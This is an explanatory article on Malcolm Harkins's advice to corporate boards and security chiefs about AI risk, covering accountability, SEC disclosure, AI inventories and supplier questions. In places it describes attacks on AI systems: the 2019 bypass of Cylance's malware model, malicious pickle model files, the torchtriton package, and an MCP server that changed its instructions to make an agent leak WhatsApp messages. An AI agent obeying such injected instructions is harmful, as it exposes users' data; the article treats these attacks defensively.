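# Malcolm Harkins on how boards and security chiefs should govern AI in companies

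## Who Malcolm Harkins is and what a chief security and trust officer does

Malcolm Harkins is a corporate security executive who advises boards of directors and security chiefs on the risks of using artificial intelligence (AI) in their companies. Harkins ran information security at the chipmaker Intel, then moved in 2015 to Cylance, which sold AI-based antivirus software. In October 2023 he became chief security and trust officer at HiddenLayer, a company in Austin, Texas, that sells security products for AI. His advice is meant more for companies that buy and use AI, such as banks, hospitals and manufacturers, than for the laboratories that build the largest systems. It covers who should be accountable when something goes wrong with AI, when a company has to tell its investors about the problem, how it can find the AI it already uses, including any that nobody approved, and what its security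 chief should do about these issues.

Shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee a company. The board hires and fires the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and otherwise leaves the business to management. The chief information security officer, or CISO, is the member of management who runs the company's information security, from choosing antivirus software to responding to break-ins. CISOs work with controls, which are measures that prevent, detect or limit harm, such as a firewall, a scan of incoming email or a rule that a second person must approve a payment.

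An AI model is a trained program that turns inputs into predictions, text or actions. Harkins (2017), in *Written Statement for the Record of Malcolm Harkins*, explained training to US senators using the example of adding 1 and 1. In ordinary programming, a person writes the procedure for addition, enters 1+1 and gets 2. In machine learning, the person gives the computer both 1+1 and 2, and the computer works out a procedure that leads from one to the other. Real models need many examples, and training produces a large set of numbers that no programmer wrote and that people find hard to inspect. Predictive models classify or score things, for instance by marking a payment as likely fraud. Generative models, such as those behind ChatGPT, produce content.

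### From finance to security

Harkins came to security from finance, with an economics degree and an MBA in finance and accounting. Before Intel, they ran credit operations in Southern California for a department store group, with a few million cards in circulation. In a 2025 podcast interview with ReversingLabs, a software security company, Harkins recalled that the business earned the most when it allowed bad debt of about 2 percent, half from customers who could not pay and half from fraud. Presumably a stricter policy would have turned away too many good customers. This background is unusual for a security chief, and it shows in how often Harkins's later advice addresses how much loss a company should accept for how much gain.

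Harkins spent almost 24 years at Intel, the first ten or so in business and finance. Foundry's *Malcolm Harkins*, a profile for a May 2026 conference, lists the posts: procurement, profit and loss for the Flash Product Group, an e-commerce hosting venture in the late 1990s, delivery of Intel's finance and HR systems, and compliance with Sarbanes-Oxley, the 2002 US law that requires executives to vouch for their company's financial reporting.

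The change came in late 2001. Two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, had spread across corporate networks that summer and autumn, and the September 11 attacks had made large companies think about physical disruption as well. Andy Grove, Intel's chairman, pressed the company's officers hard, including the chief information officer (CIO), the executive in charge of its computer systems. Harkins told ReversingLabs that the CIO then called because Harkins knew the business and understood risk. Harkins took over IT security and business continuity, with the goal of preventing any material or significant event at Intel.

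Harkins's job at Intel grew into that of CISO, reporting to the CIO. Around 2006 they also ran the company's business applications, where a small data science team was already at work, so they knew corporate AI long before ChatGPT. For a little over two years before leaving, they were Intel's first chief security and privacy officer, responsible for securing both what Intel sold and what it used. Their book, *Managing Risk and Information Security: Protect to Enable*, was published in December 2012, with a second edition in 2016. The subtitle sums up its argument that a company protects its systems so that it can do more with them.

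### What "trust" adds to the title

Harkins joined Cylance as its global CISO. In July 2016, the company created an Office of Security and Trust and gave Harkins a matching title. Cylance announced that Harkins would continue to report to the chief executive, Stuart McClure. Cylance (2016) also published a long post in which Harkins explained why the word "trust" was included.

That post defines trust as competence, which means having skills and using them, and character, which means integrity, values and principles. This definition is loose, and most executives would claim both. The post has more substance on the scope of the job. Harkins argued that a security chief should consider what each risk could do to the business, its customers and society. Companies tend to consider only the business. As an example, Harkins later told ReversingLabs that Ford kept shipping the Pinto, a 1970s car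 with a notoriously vulnerable fuel tank, for years because it weighed the cost of delay to itself and not the danger to others.

Most CISOs, Harkins observed in the same post, report to the CIO. Companies judge CIOs on cost, system availability and the rollout of new functions, which are easier to measure than security. A CISO who wants to delay a launch must therefore persuade a boss whose targets depend on launching. Harkins wanted security and trust to report to the chief executive, and suggested that the IT department report to the security and trust office. At a minimum, Harkins asked for a separation of duty, with the security chief and the CIO as peers.

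The two proposals are hard to reconcile. If IT reports to the security chief, the same executive runs the systems and checks them. Harkins had direct responsibility for both at Cylance. That executive would have less reason than a CIO to neglect security, but would have no peer to notice any neglect. The peer arrangement is more modest and easier to defend.

Harkins also held that the security chief should carry some of the blame. Unlike doctors and accountants, security managers can't lose the right to practice for failing their professional duties. Harkins described some who keep a risk register (a list of known dangers with cost estimates), hand it to other executives to decide on, and consider their job done. The Cylance post treats this as an abdication and argues that security chiefs should share responsibility for risk decisions equally with the other executives and the board, and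 should speak up when they think a superior is wrong. A CISO might reasonably object to equal responsibility without equal power over the budget, which is one reason the reporting line matters so much to the argument.

Harkins has since held the same title at several companies. The Org's *Malcolm Harkins*, a career listing, shows the post at Cymatic from July 2019 to April 2021, and ISC2's *Malcolm Harkins*, a speaker page at a professional body for security staff, shows it at Epiphany Systems. The described duties have barely changed either. HiddenLayer's appointment notice of October 2023 made Harkins responsible for "enabling business growth" through trusted systems and for outreach to other security leaders (HiddenLayer, 2023), which is close to what Harkins had written about the Cylance job seven years before. The role therefore reflects a good deal of Harkins's own idea of it, and a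 chief trust officer at another company may do something quite different.

Harkins told ReversingLabs in March 2025 that they oversee HiddenLayer's internal risk controls and compliance, spend a lot of time on public policy, and "dabble" in social responsibility. Harkins reports to the chief executive, according to Foundry. The job therefore combines the usual internal duties of a CISO with a large public role.

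Harkins appears to still hold the post. HiddenLayer (2026) used the title on March 10, 2026, when it announced that the trade publication CSO had chosen Harkins for its Hall of Fame, and the title also appeared in the conference program for that May. Harkins also sits on the governing board of the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that works on shared security practices, according to the RSA Conference speaker page *Malcolm Harkins*.

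### The attack on Cylance's model

Much of what Harkins now tells boards goes back to an episode in the summer of 2019. Cylance's main product used a predictive model to assess whether a file was malicious before it could run. Older antivirus programs relied on lists of known threats, which could include a threat only after someone had been attacked with it. In the 2017 Senate statement, Harkins called Cylance's approach "future-proof", but he also warned that new technologies, including AI, would do harm if their makers designed them badly.

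On July 18, 2019, the Australian firm Skylight Cyber published a report titled "Cylance, I Kill You!" Its researchers had found a way to make Cylance's model classify malicious files as safe. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, pointed out that they had not told Cylance first, though most researchers give a company time to prepare a fix. BlackBerry, the former phone maker, had bought Cylance earlier that year, and Harkins had left in June.

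Accounts differ on how serious the flaw was. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed it and promised a fix within days, but on July 21 denied that the bypass was universal, saying that the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. Harkins later described it to ReversingLabs as a "universal bypass" and a breach by "threat actors", although it was the work of researchers who published what they found. Harkins also said that the repair took months and that BlackBerry lost customer trust and some renewals as a result, but gave no figures and had already left when it happened.

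The most useful judgment came from CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws. It expected the fix to stop the specific trick and make similar ones harder to find. But it expected no easy solution, because it considered the flaw part of a broader family of weaknesses in machine learning. Programmers can often fix ordinary software by correcting the faulty line, but a model has no such line, and after one repair it may still be open to a variation on the same attack. On this point, Harkins' reading of the case does not depend on the dispute over the word "universal".

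Harkins presented that interpretation to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency whose security guidance many companies follow. In comments Harkins signed in February 2024, HiddenLayer (2024) listed the assurances Cylance had at the time: SOC 2, an audit standard for service companies; FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services; and PCI, the security standard for payment cards. HiddenLayer said that neither these nor any of Cylance's other controls had "mitigated this adversarial AI attack".

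The claim is believable but narrower than it sounds. Those schemes examine how a company guards its systems and data, not whether its model can be fooled, so a company could honestly pass all of them and still sell a model with this weakness. That is reason enough for a board not to accept a certificate as an answer to a question about AI. But one case at one company is weaker support for Harkins' general view that ordinary security controls do not protect models. Harkins also had a stake in the explanation. They had overseen Cylance's controls until a few weeks before the attack, and the most favorable account for them was that no existing control would have stopped it. CERT/CC reported that Cylance's remedy included changes to the model itself, so harder testing of the model might have found the problem earlier.

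Harkins conceded to ReversingLabs that Cylance's staff had always known that the traditional controls did not directly protect the models. The staff accepted the risk and relied on testing and validation, which they thought reasonable because nobody seemed to be attacking models in practice. Harkins now warns other executives against this reasoning, because a company that cannot detect attacks on its models has no reason to be reassured when it finds none.

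### HiddenLayer and Harkins' commercial interest

Three of the Cylance employees who handled the response, Chris Sestito, Jim Ballard and Tanner Burns, founded HiddenLayer in March 2022, with Harkins as an adviser. Companies already used software to monitor laptops and servers for signs of attack, and the founders wanted the same for models. This is called runtime protection, which means monitoring a model and blocking attacks while it is in use, as opposed to checking it before release. HiddenLayer's early runtime product monitored a model's inputs and outputs, and could raise an alert, isolate an attacker or give them misleading answers. Harkins believes that such a tool would have caught the 2019 attack, and it may have, but the product did not exist then.

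Harkins has a conflict of interest, because he recommends AI discovery (finding the models and tools a company has), model scanning and runtime protection as types of control, and HiddenLayer sells all three. The conflict is clearest in the 2024 letter to NIST, in which HiddenLayer described its flagship product and asked the agency to write requirements for similar purpose-built tools into its standards. The outreach to other security leaders also has a commercial side, since those leaders buy such tools.

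On September 2, 2026, HiddenLayer (2026) announced a $100 million funding round led by Delta-v Capital, with Morgan Stanley and Microsoft's venture fund among the other investors. The round brought its total funding to over $155 million, according to SecurityWeek's *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*. The company also reported that its annual recurring revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year, but didn't disclose the amount.

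Harkins's commercial interest affects some of his advice more than the rest, and it doesn't make any of it wrong. He was arguing about reporting lines and shared accountability six years before HiddenLayer existed, and a company can act on those arguments without buying anything. His recommendations to scan models and monitor them in use need more support from independent sources.

There is little such support. Most public information about Harkins' views comes from Harkins' own interviews, talks, Senate statement, letter to NIST, and opinion articles, such as the one on "turf wars" over responsibility for AI security listed under CyberScoop's *Malcolm Harkins*. Harkins' employers issued the press releases, and the conference biographies largely repeat them. Many of the figures Harkins quotes come from surveys that HiddenLayer ran or commissioned. On the Cylance case, at least, Harkins' version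 can be compared with accounts from a reporter and CERT/CC.

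## What boards should own, decide and disclose

Harkins wants boards to oversee AI security because many companies now make material gains from AI, through higher revenue or lower costs. A gain is material if it is important enough that a reasonable investor would want to know about it. An attacker who corrupts or disables the model behind such a gain could do material harm. Directors have to oversee material risks, including this one, and if the risk is large enough the company may have to tell its investors.

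Harkins told ReversingLabs, "if I'm getting material benefit and it's compromised, it's material risk." In an interview with Goodchild (2025), in *Cyber Means Business*, he also called it a fiduciary issue, part of the legal duty that directors and executives owe to the company and its shareholders. This is a fair description of what a good board does, but the legal duty is looser. Courts in Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, hold directors liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith, for example by setting up no reporting system or by ignoring clear warnings. A board that asked for reports on AI and misjudged them would probably not be liable.

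A common excuse for not protecting AI models is that only employees can reach them. Harkins described hearing it from a security executive who was then considering HiddenLayer's products. Harkins asked whether the company gave extra protection to its sensitive databases and factory systems, which were also on the internal network. It did, because their failure would be expensive. Harkins saw no reason to treat a model of similar value differently, and it's hard to find one.

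As evidence that the benefit is material, Harkins cited HiddenLayer's 2025 survey, in which 89 percent of respondents said their models were business-critical. CIO Influence's *HiddenLayer AI Threat Landscape Report Reveals AI Breaches on the Rise*, a repost of the company's press release, gives the wording as "critical to their organization's success". "Material benefit" was Harkins' own interpretation. The respondents were IT leaders, who may not know what a model contributes to earnings.

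### What US companies have to disclose

In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted the two rules that matter most here. Both apply to public companies, and neither mentions AI.

Regulation S-K lists what the SEC requires in a company's annual report, Form 10-K. Under Item 106, the company must describe how it assesses and manages material cybersecurity risks and how its board oversees them. Companies file Form 8-K when something important happens between regular reports. According to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*, Item 1.05 of that form requires a company to disclose an incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely impact, within four business days of determining that the incident is material.

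The four days start when the company decides the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident, although it may not delay that decision unreasonably. The rule covers only "unauthorized" occurrences on or through the company's systems, such as an attacker tampering with a pricing model. It probably doesn't cover a model that starts to misprice goods because the market has changed, though the company might have to report the losses elsewhere.

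Companies often disclose an incident before they have decided whether it is material. In May 2024 the SEC discouraged them from using Item 1.05 for such disclosures, according to Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), because the item is for incidents a company has judged material. Many now use Item 8.01, a general heading for other events. A two-year tracker from ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) put the ratio of Item 1.05 to Item 8.01 filings at 29 to 50. According to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a vendor of filings data, the medical device maker Stryker used Item 8.01 on March 11, 2026, saying it had "not yet determined" whether its incident was likely to have a material impact. A board that discovers an attack on an important model can therefore tell investors early without conceding that the damage is material.

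Both rules appear to have survived into late 2026 despite industry opposition. On April 10, five financial trade associations asked the SEC to repeal or sharply narrow them, according to the legal blog Free Writings & Perspectives. The associations objected that no other single risk has its own detailed disclosure requirement. *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026) reported that bank groups were still pressing their case in June. The SEC plans a wider rewrite of its disclosure requirements, but Haughey (2026), in *Securities Alert*, did not expect it before the middle of 2027. The SEC's November proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), would amend other parts of Regulation S-K but not Item 106.

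Enforcement has changed too. The SEC dropped its case against the software company SolarWinds in November 2025, and lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg expected the agency to be less aggressive but still punish companies for hiding material incidents. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* (2026) also describes what companies had begun to write about AI in their annual reports. HP expected AI to make attacks more sophisticated, and Broadcom warned of deepfake attacks. Both warnings are about criminals who use AI against the company. Harkins is more worried about criminals who attack the company's own AI, and a board could approve a long paragraph on AI threats that doesn't address those attacks.

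### Does a large benefit make the risk material?

Harkins infers risk from benefit too quickly. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on how probable it is and how large its effect would be, given the company's overall activity. The benefit from a model gives some idea of how large a loss could be, but not of how probable it is.

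A model's share of revenue can overstate how much an outage would put at risk. Suppose a company has $2 billion in annual revenue, $200 million of which comes through one model that recommends products and quotes prices. By Harkins' reasoning, the model is plainly material because it handles a tenth of revenue. If an attacker disabled it for two weeks, the revenue at risk would be $200 million × 2/52, or about $7.7 million, which is 0.4 percent of the company's annual revenue. The real loss might be smaller, since some customers would come back later or buy by phone. An outage would have to last half a year to put 5 percent of annual revenue at risk.

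The loss would be a larger share of profit than of revenue. If the company keeps 5 percent of its revenue as profit, it earns $100 million a year, and losing $7.7 million of sales while its costs stayed the same would reduce that by almost 8 percent. Lawyers could disagree about whether a loss of that size would matter to investors.

Other failures could cost far more. An attacker might make the model quote prices slightly too low, and nobody might notice for months. Or the model might leak the records of 4 million customers. If letters, credit monitoring and legal settlements came to $30 a customer, the bill would be $120 million, more than a year's profit, even if the system never went down.

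The leak would cost just as much if it came from an internal chatbot that had access to the same records but earned the company nothing. So a model's risk may be much larger or smaller than its benefit. Harkins partly acknowledged this when he warned ReversingLabs that attackers could use even a low-risk model to get into the rest of the company. A board that ranked its models only by revenue would miss that chatbot, so it should also ask what data each model can reach and what actions each can take.

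Harkins' view of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's systems and demand payment, has a similar problem. He reasoned that a company would pay only if refusing could do it material harm. But a large company might pay a small ransom because rebuilding the systems would cost more. Michelle Reed, a lawyer at Paul Hastings, told Bloomberg Government that a ransomware attack may not be material, depending on the company's size, balance sheet and ability to withstand it. Reed advised companies to document how they reached their decision, and a board can insist on that whatever the decision is.

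### The design goal and two tests of it at Intel

Once a board accepts that some AI risks could be material, it has to decide what it expects from its security staff. Harkins says most companies choose badly. When he asks other security chiefs what their goal is, they tend to mention compliance with a standard, "managing risk" or a maturity score, which rates how developed a company's security practices are. He says he doesn't know what a maturity level of 3.2 means. He thinks compliance with the payment card standard allows a company to take cards but proves little beyond that.

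Harkins wants a pass-or-fail design goal as plain as a target for revenue or net income. At Intel, the goal was to have no material or significant event. He accepted that smaller failures would always happen and tried to keep the chance of a material one near zero. Cylance added a second goal, that only a nation-state should be able to break in, and even then with effort. He compared this to a fireproof safe's rating for how long its contents will survive at a given temperature.

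The goal appeals to boards because it doesn't change with the technology. Directors who don't understand how a model works can still ask whether its failure could cause a material event, and what management would do about it. If it could, Harkins wants the company to either pay to reduce the risk or disclose it.

Harkins' best example is from 2010, when McAfee, then Intel's antivirus supplier, sent out a faulty update that disabled 26,562 of Intel's computers within seconds. Harkins put this at about a quarter of the machines used by office workers and compared the effect to a ransomware attack. Yet Intel suffered no material impact, which Harkins credited to the design goal. Harkins didn't explain which backups, spare machines or procedures made the difference, and Intel's size must have helped. A small firm that lost a quarter of its computers might have missed payroll. The case is also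 a reason not to assume that an important system is a material risk, since office computers are about as important as any system a company has.

In the other case, in early 2010, Harkins was midway through investigating an intrusion at Intel by an advanced persistent threat, a skilled attacker who stays hidden in a network for a long time. Harkins saw that it could have a material impact and went to Intel's general counsel, who brought in the company's head of securities law and outside disclosure lawyers. The lawyers followed the technical investigation as it progressed and concluded that Intel had to disclose the incident. Intel did so in its financial filings that February, more than thirteen years before the SEC adopted its current rules. Harkins told this story to show that the duty to disclose was not new. Harkins thought it "a shame" that the SEC had to spell it out, and said that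 many companies had been hiding such incidents.

The intrusion looks like at least a near miss by Harkins' own standard, since his design goal was to keep even the potential for a material event close to zero. It also exposes a weakness in that goal. A security chief whose success depends on having no material events has a reason to decide that a bad incident wasn't material, and that decision also determines whether investors hear about it. Harkins avoided this problem in 2010 by taking the question to the lawyers early. A board that adopts the goal should make that a rule, and have materiality decided by someone who isn't judged on the result.

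The goal is also a poor year-to-year measure of security. A company with weak security may go several years without a material event because nobody has attacked it. So the board still needs evidence about controls, including some of the test results and compliance reports that Harkins considers by-products.

### Signed attestations

Harkins would also like "almost the equivalent of a Sarbanes Oxley for cybersecurity". That act requires executives to vouch for financial reports and management to assess the controls behind them. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also check the assessment. In Harkins' version, companies would attest to the state of their security controls for the technology they sell and the technology they use. They would declare that they were doing their best to limit material harm to shareholders, customers and potentially society.

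A signature would probably get executives' attention. Harkins credits their own Sarbanes-Oxley work at Intel for the decision to raise the 2010 intrusion with lawyers. The proposal would also go further than Item 106, which requires a company to describe its process but not to vouch that it works.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what executive sign-off would cost for AI. To sign honestly, an executive would need an inventory of the company's AI, a test of the controls on each system and records that an outsider could check. If a company had 50 models and each took 40 hours a year to test and document, the work would take 2,000 hours, or about one full-time employee, before any audit fees or repairs. The work would grow with the number of models more than with revenue, so it would be hardest on small companies that use a lot of AI. Auditors also agree far less on what a well-controlled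 model looks like than on what a correct balance sheet looks like.

The phrase "to the best of your abilities" protects an honest executive from punishment for an attack that nobody could have stopped, but it also makes a careless attestation hard to disprove. Extending the attestation to cover harm to society would make it vaguer still, because securities law has no test for such harm.

The SEC is moving in the opposite direction. In May 2026 it proposed requiring auditors to check financial controls only at companies that have at least $2 billion in publicly held shares and meet other conditions. The agency estimates that this would newly exempt 26.7 percent of the companies that file with it, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. It is therefore unlikely to require new audits for AI. A board could still ask its executives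 for a signed statement each year, which would cost much less than an audit, without waiting for a law.

### Committees without clear owners

Harkins told ReversingLabs that most companies of a decent size set up some kind of AI committee after ChatGPT appeared. Harkins thinks that many of them govern in name only, that people below the committee don't know who makes which decision or who answers for the result, and that the accountability is "all mucked up". Harkins admitted that this was a bit of an overstatement.

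The evidence comes mainly from HiddenLayer, which gains if companies worry about the answers. For its 2025 report, it surveyed 250 IT leaders, and 76 percent reported ongoing internal debate about which teams should control AI security. HiddenLayer (2026) surveyed 250 IT and security leaders, and 73 percent reported "internal conflict over ownership of AI security controls". The three-point drop doesn't show an improvement, because the wording changed from "debate" to "conflict", at least in the press releases, and each figure would have a margin of error of about five points even with random samples. HiddenLayer's announcements don't explain how it found its respondents, so the true uncertainty is larger.

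A company whose data science and security teams argue over who owns a new control may be in better shape than one where nobody has raised the question. Still, about three-quarters of respondents reported a dispute over ownership two years running, which makes Harkins' complaint at least plausible.

HiddenLayer gives two sample sizes for its *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026). The press release gives 250, but the report's web page refers to "research from 500+ security professionals". HiddenLayer doesn't explain the larger number, which might combine the 2025 and 2026 surveys or include people the company consulted in other ways. The press release attributes its percentages to the survey of 250, so that is the number to use when judging them.

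In the 2025 survey, 45 percent of organizations had chosen not to report an AI-related breach because they feared for their reputation. In the 2026 survey, 53 percent admitted that they had withheld breach reports for fear of backlash, although 85 percent supported mandatory disclosure. With samples this small, the eight-point rise could be due to chance.

The figures also don't show that half of these companies broke the law. HiddenLayer's summaries don't specify whether the missing report should have gone to investors, customers, a regulator or the public, and many of the incidents may have been too minor to require one. Harkins conceded that some probably didn't need disclosure, but he was still startled and suspected that others did. The 2026 results are hard to reconcile. Some 31 percent of organizations didn't know whether they had suffered an AI breach in the past year, and others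 presumably knew that they had not. For 53 percent to have withheld a report, nearly all the rest must have done so, unless that figure includes older breaches or excludes some respondents.

The 31 percent figure may be the more useful one for a board, because a company that doesn't know whether it had a breach can't decide whether the breach was material. Without that decision, the four-day disclosure period never begins.

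### Who should own the risk

Harkins does not name a single owner in either interview. Asked by ReversingLabs, Harkins listed data science teams, IT and security as candidates but left the question open. In the interview with Goodchild, Harkins said security chiefs should be "choice architects" who help shape how the business uses AI, which gives them a role in the decision but not ownership of it. While at Cylance, Harkins had argued that the security chief should share responsibility equally with other executives and the board. Harkins therefore demands clear decision rights but leaves each company to assign them.

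The CISO is the obvious candidate because security staff know how attackers work, already run the company's incident response and can apply the same standards to every department. But the CISO doesn't earn the revenue from a pricing model and is badly placed to judge how much of that revenue to give up for safety. Many AI failures, such as a model that treats some loan applicants unfairly, also have nothing to do with security. And a CISO who reports to the CIO may not have the power to stop a launch.

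A senior committee brings more of the necessary knowledge together. In *The boardroom wants answers on AI. Are you ready?*, Thomas (2026) recommends one that includes the CISO, the heads of compliance, privacy and audit, and executives who run parts of the business. Thomas, a company director who formerly led internal audit at Uber and General Motors, wants it to have real authority, report regularly to the board, and treat AI in the company's products separately from back-office AI, because the two carry different risks. The article is an opinion piece and gives no evidence that companies with such committees have fewer incidents.

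Thomas also asks whether an executive can honestly tell the board who is in charge of AI. A committee is a weak answer, because each member can assume that someone else is dealing with a problem. Thomas seems aware of this and insists that ownership be "unambiguous at every level", but doesn't name the owner either. The head of audit's seat on the committee is also questionable, because if internal auditors help make its decisions, they will later have to check their own work.

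The remaining candidate is the executive whose business uses the model, such as the head of sales in the invented company. This executive benefits from the model, controls the budget and can switch the model off, so they can weigh a loss against a gain as Harkins once did with bad debt on store cards. But they also have the strongest reason to play down the danger, much as a CIO who oversees security does.

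Companies should probably make the business executive the owner of each model and limit what that executive can decide alone. The CISO would set the minimum controls and could take a disagreement directly to the chief executive or the board. The committee would settle disputes and handle models that several departments share. The general counsel would lead the decision on whether an incident is material, as at Intel in 2010. This arrangement fits Harkins' principles, although he hasn't proposed it in this form, and it gives the board one person to call when a model fails. It only works for models the company knows it has, which is why Thomas wants the committee to produce a full inventory as one of its first results.

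## Listing the AI in use and dealing with unapproved tools

An AI inventory is a maintained list of the AI models, tools, agents and features that a company builds, buys or uses. Harkins explained how to start one in the 2024 letter to NIST, in which HiddenLayer put discovery first among its recommended controls.

The search starts with software the company has already bought. Suppliers often add AI in updates, so an old purchase record may not show it. The company then looks for AI it is developing itself. The letter suggests counting the data scientists and data engineers on the payroll and the consultants under contract, since a department that employs four data scientists is almost certainly building something. The company also has to find any pretrained models, which outsiders train and publish in public repositories such as Hugging Face. The search covers the company's own servers,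 staff devices and every cloud service it rents.

Payroll records are a less reliable guide to who is building software than they were in 2024, because an accounts clerk with a coding assistant can now build a working tool in an afternoon. Digital IT News' *AI-Generated Code* describes a survey of more than 400 security chiefs and practitioners in which every organization had AI-generated code, and 30 percent said AI wrote most of theirs.

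Once a company has a list of its AI systems, it assesses what each one brings the business, what would happen if someone compromised it and how an attacker might do that. The company can build much of the list from existing records, without buying a discovery tool. Harkins told ReversingLabs that security teams should build the AI inventory into their existing asset management. Expense claims are also worth checking, because a team may have put a chatbot subscription on a company card.

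HiddenLayer (2024) surveyed 150 IT security and data science leaders, whose companies had an average of 1,689 AI models in production, though a few very large companies could account for much of that average. Even at one hour per model, listing that many would take one employee most of a working year, so a company should probably start with the departments that hold sensitive data or can move money.

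### An invented example

An insurer's first five lines might look like this.

| System | Owner | Source | Data | Business benefit | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car insurance pricing model | Head of car insurance | Consultants who have since left | Driving records, addresses | Prices $300 million of premiums a year | Check who can change it |
| Fraud detection model | Head of claims | Public repository, with in-house changes | Claims, medical reports | Stops $6 million of false claims a year | Scan the file and record its version |
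| Claims agent | Head of customer service | Supplier's product with three outside tools | Policies, bank details | Settles 4,000 small claims a month, up to $500 each | List its tools and cap its daily payments |
| Meeting summaries | CIO | New feature in existing video software | Whatever staff say in meetings | Saves time on notes | Question the supplier; switch off for legal meetings |
| Free chatbot | Nobody yet | Public website | Unknown, perhaps medical details | Faster letters to customers | Ask staff how they use it; name an owner |

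If an attacker made the pricing model quote 2 percent too low and nobody noticed for six months, the insurer would lose $300 million × 2% × 6/12, or $3 million. An attacker who tricked the claims agent into paying 200 false claims of $500 each would cause a loss of $100,000. On these figures, the pricing model should come first, especially as the people who understood it have left, even though the agent sounds more dangerous because it pays out money by itself. Nobody can estimate the potential loss from the chatbot yet, because nobody knows what staff have typed into it.

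### Malware in public model repositories

The insurer needs to scan its fraud model because a downloaded model can carry malware. Some common file formats hold program code as well as the model's numbers. One of them, pickle, which many Python programmers use to save models, can run code as soon as someone loads the file. HiddenLayer demonstrated in December 2022 that an attacker could deliver ransomware through a model. Harkins told ReversingLabs that a company may scan an emailed PDF half a dozen times before anyone opens it, yet let its staff download a model and build on it without any scan.

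HiddenLayer reported that 45 percent in the 2025 survey identified breaches from malware in models from public repositories, compared with 33 percent for chatbots and 21 percent for third-party applications. In 2026, it reported 35 percent for malware, still the most common answer. The fall is hard to interpret because the 2026 category also included code repositories, which should have raised the number. Harkins presented the 45 percent as a share of incidents, but the press release seems to describe a share of respondents, which would count a company with ten breaches the same as a company with one.

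Companies still download AI models from public repositories. Anvilogic's *HiddenLayer's 2025 Threat Report Reveals 5 Leading AI Risks* (2025) reports that 97 percent of respondents used models from these repositories, and HiddenLayer's 2026 figure for open repositories was 93 percent.

A better-documented case is the attack on PyTorch, a widely used library for building models. In late December 2022, an attacker published a malicious package under the name of a PyTorch component, torchtriton. For five days, anyone who installed the library's test version on Linux got the attacker's package, which stole password files and login keys. A scan of model files alone would have missed it, because the package was supporting software. A company whose inventory recorded which libraries each team had installed, and when, could have checked quickly whether it was affected.

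### Questions for suppliers

A company usually can't inspect the AI inside a product it buys, so Harkins wants it to ask the supplier where the model came from, whether the supplier scanned it, and how the supplier protects it in use, handles incidents and checks that the outputs are sound.

Pearcy (2025) gives a longer list in *AI Security*, a HiddenLayer article. Members of the Security for AI Council met at the Black Hat security conference, and those who had already questioned their vendors said the vendors "don't really know". The group then drew up the list of seven questions. Most overlap with Harkins' own, but the list also covers whether the supplier logs interactions with the model and whether it has planned for the attacks in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI. The HiddenLayer web page for 2026 includes further questions about how suppliers secure work done by agents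 and detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads.

A customer could approve one software supplier and unknowingly send its records to another, because suppliers don't always disclose who else processes the data. LaCasse reported in *How shadow AI and hidden subprocessors are challenging governance and compliance efforts* that DataGrail, a privacy software vendor, had reviewed 2,400 business software providers that advertise AI. Of these, 63.6 percent failed to disclose in their data protection assessments that another AI provider also processed data.

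The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) warns healthcare organizations that vendors don't report AI-specific risks, and recommends contracts that require transparency. At least one member of the Security for AI Council already requires vendors to give notice before they add AI to a product. This requirement is probably more useful than a questionnaire because it covers changes made after the sale. But a small insurer is unlikely to get Microsoft to agree to it, and may have to switch the AI feature off instead.

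Harkins extends the questions to firms that few companies consider technology suppliers. Lawyers may use AI to draft a patent filing or a brief in an employment lawsuit, and accountants may use it on a client's finances. An attacker who breached those models could get the client's secrets even if the client had never bought any AI. Harkins also recalls a Harvard case study of an elevator maker that used AI to move people through tall buildings 30 percent more efficiently, a system that a tenant could depend on without knowing it.

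The argument is stronger for lawyers than for elevators because a law firm holds some of its clients' most sensitive documents, while an elevator model probably holds little data. The main danger with elevators is an outage or an accident, which would matter more to a hospital than to most offices. A company with limited time should question its law firm first.

### What agents add to the inventory

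The 2024 list needs additions for AI agents, which are model-based systems that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. HiddenLayer's 2026 survey linked one in eight reported AI breaches to agents. An agent's risk depends heavily on what it can access, so recording only its model isn't enough.

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server gives an agent tools for tasks such as searching a database or sending a message. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends keeping an inventory of all such agents and tools, with their versions, patch history and known security problems. It also recommends scanning the network regularly for unauthorized servers.

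Approving a server once is not enough, because its operator can often change what it does without asking for approval again. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted server for WhatsApp and a malicious server. The malicious server's instructions were harmless at installation, but after its second use they changed to instructions that made the agent expose the user's WhatsApp messages.

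Agents can also load skills, which Trent (2026) describes in *How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest* as folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that give an agent a specialized ability. Some skills can run commands and call outside services. Trent recommends listing each agent's tools, data access and approval limits, and installing a fixed version of each skill so that it can't change unnoticed.

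Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared skills' descriptions with their behavior and found that most didn't match. The vast majority of the mismatches came from sloppy documentation, but a small share of skills combined harmless-looking abilities into ways to steal passwords or data. A company that copies descriptions into its inventory will therefore get many entries wrong.

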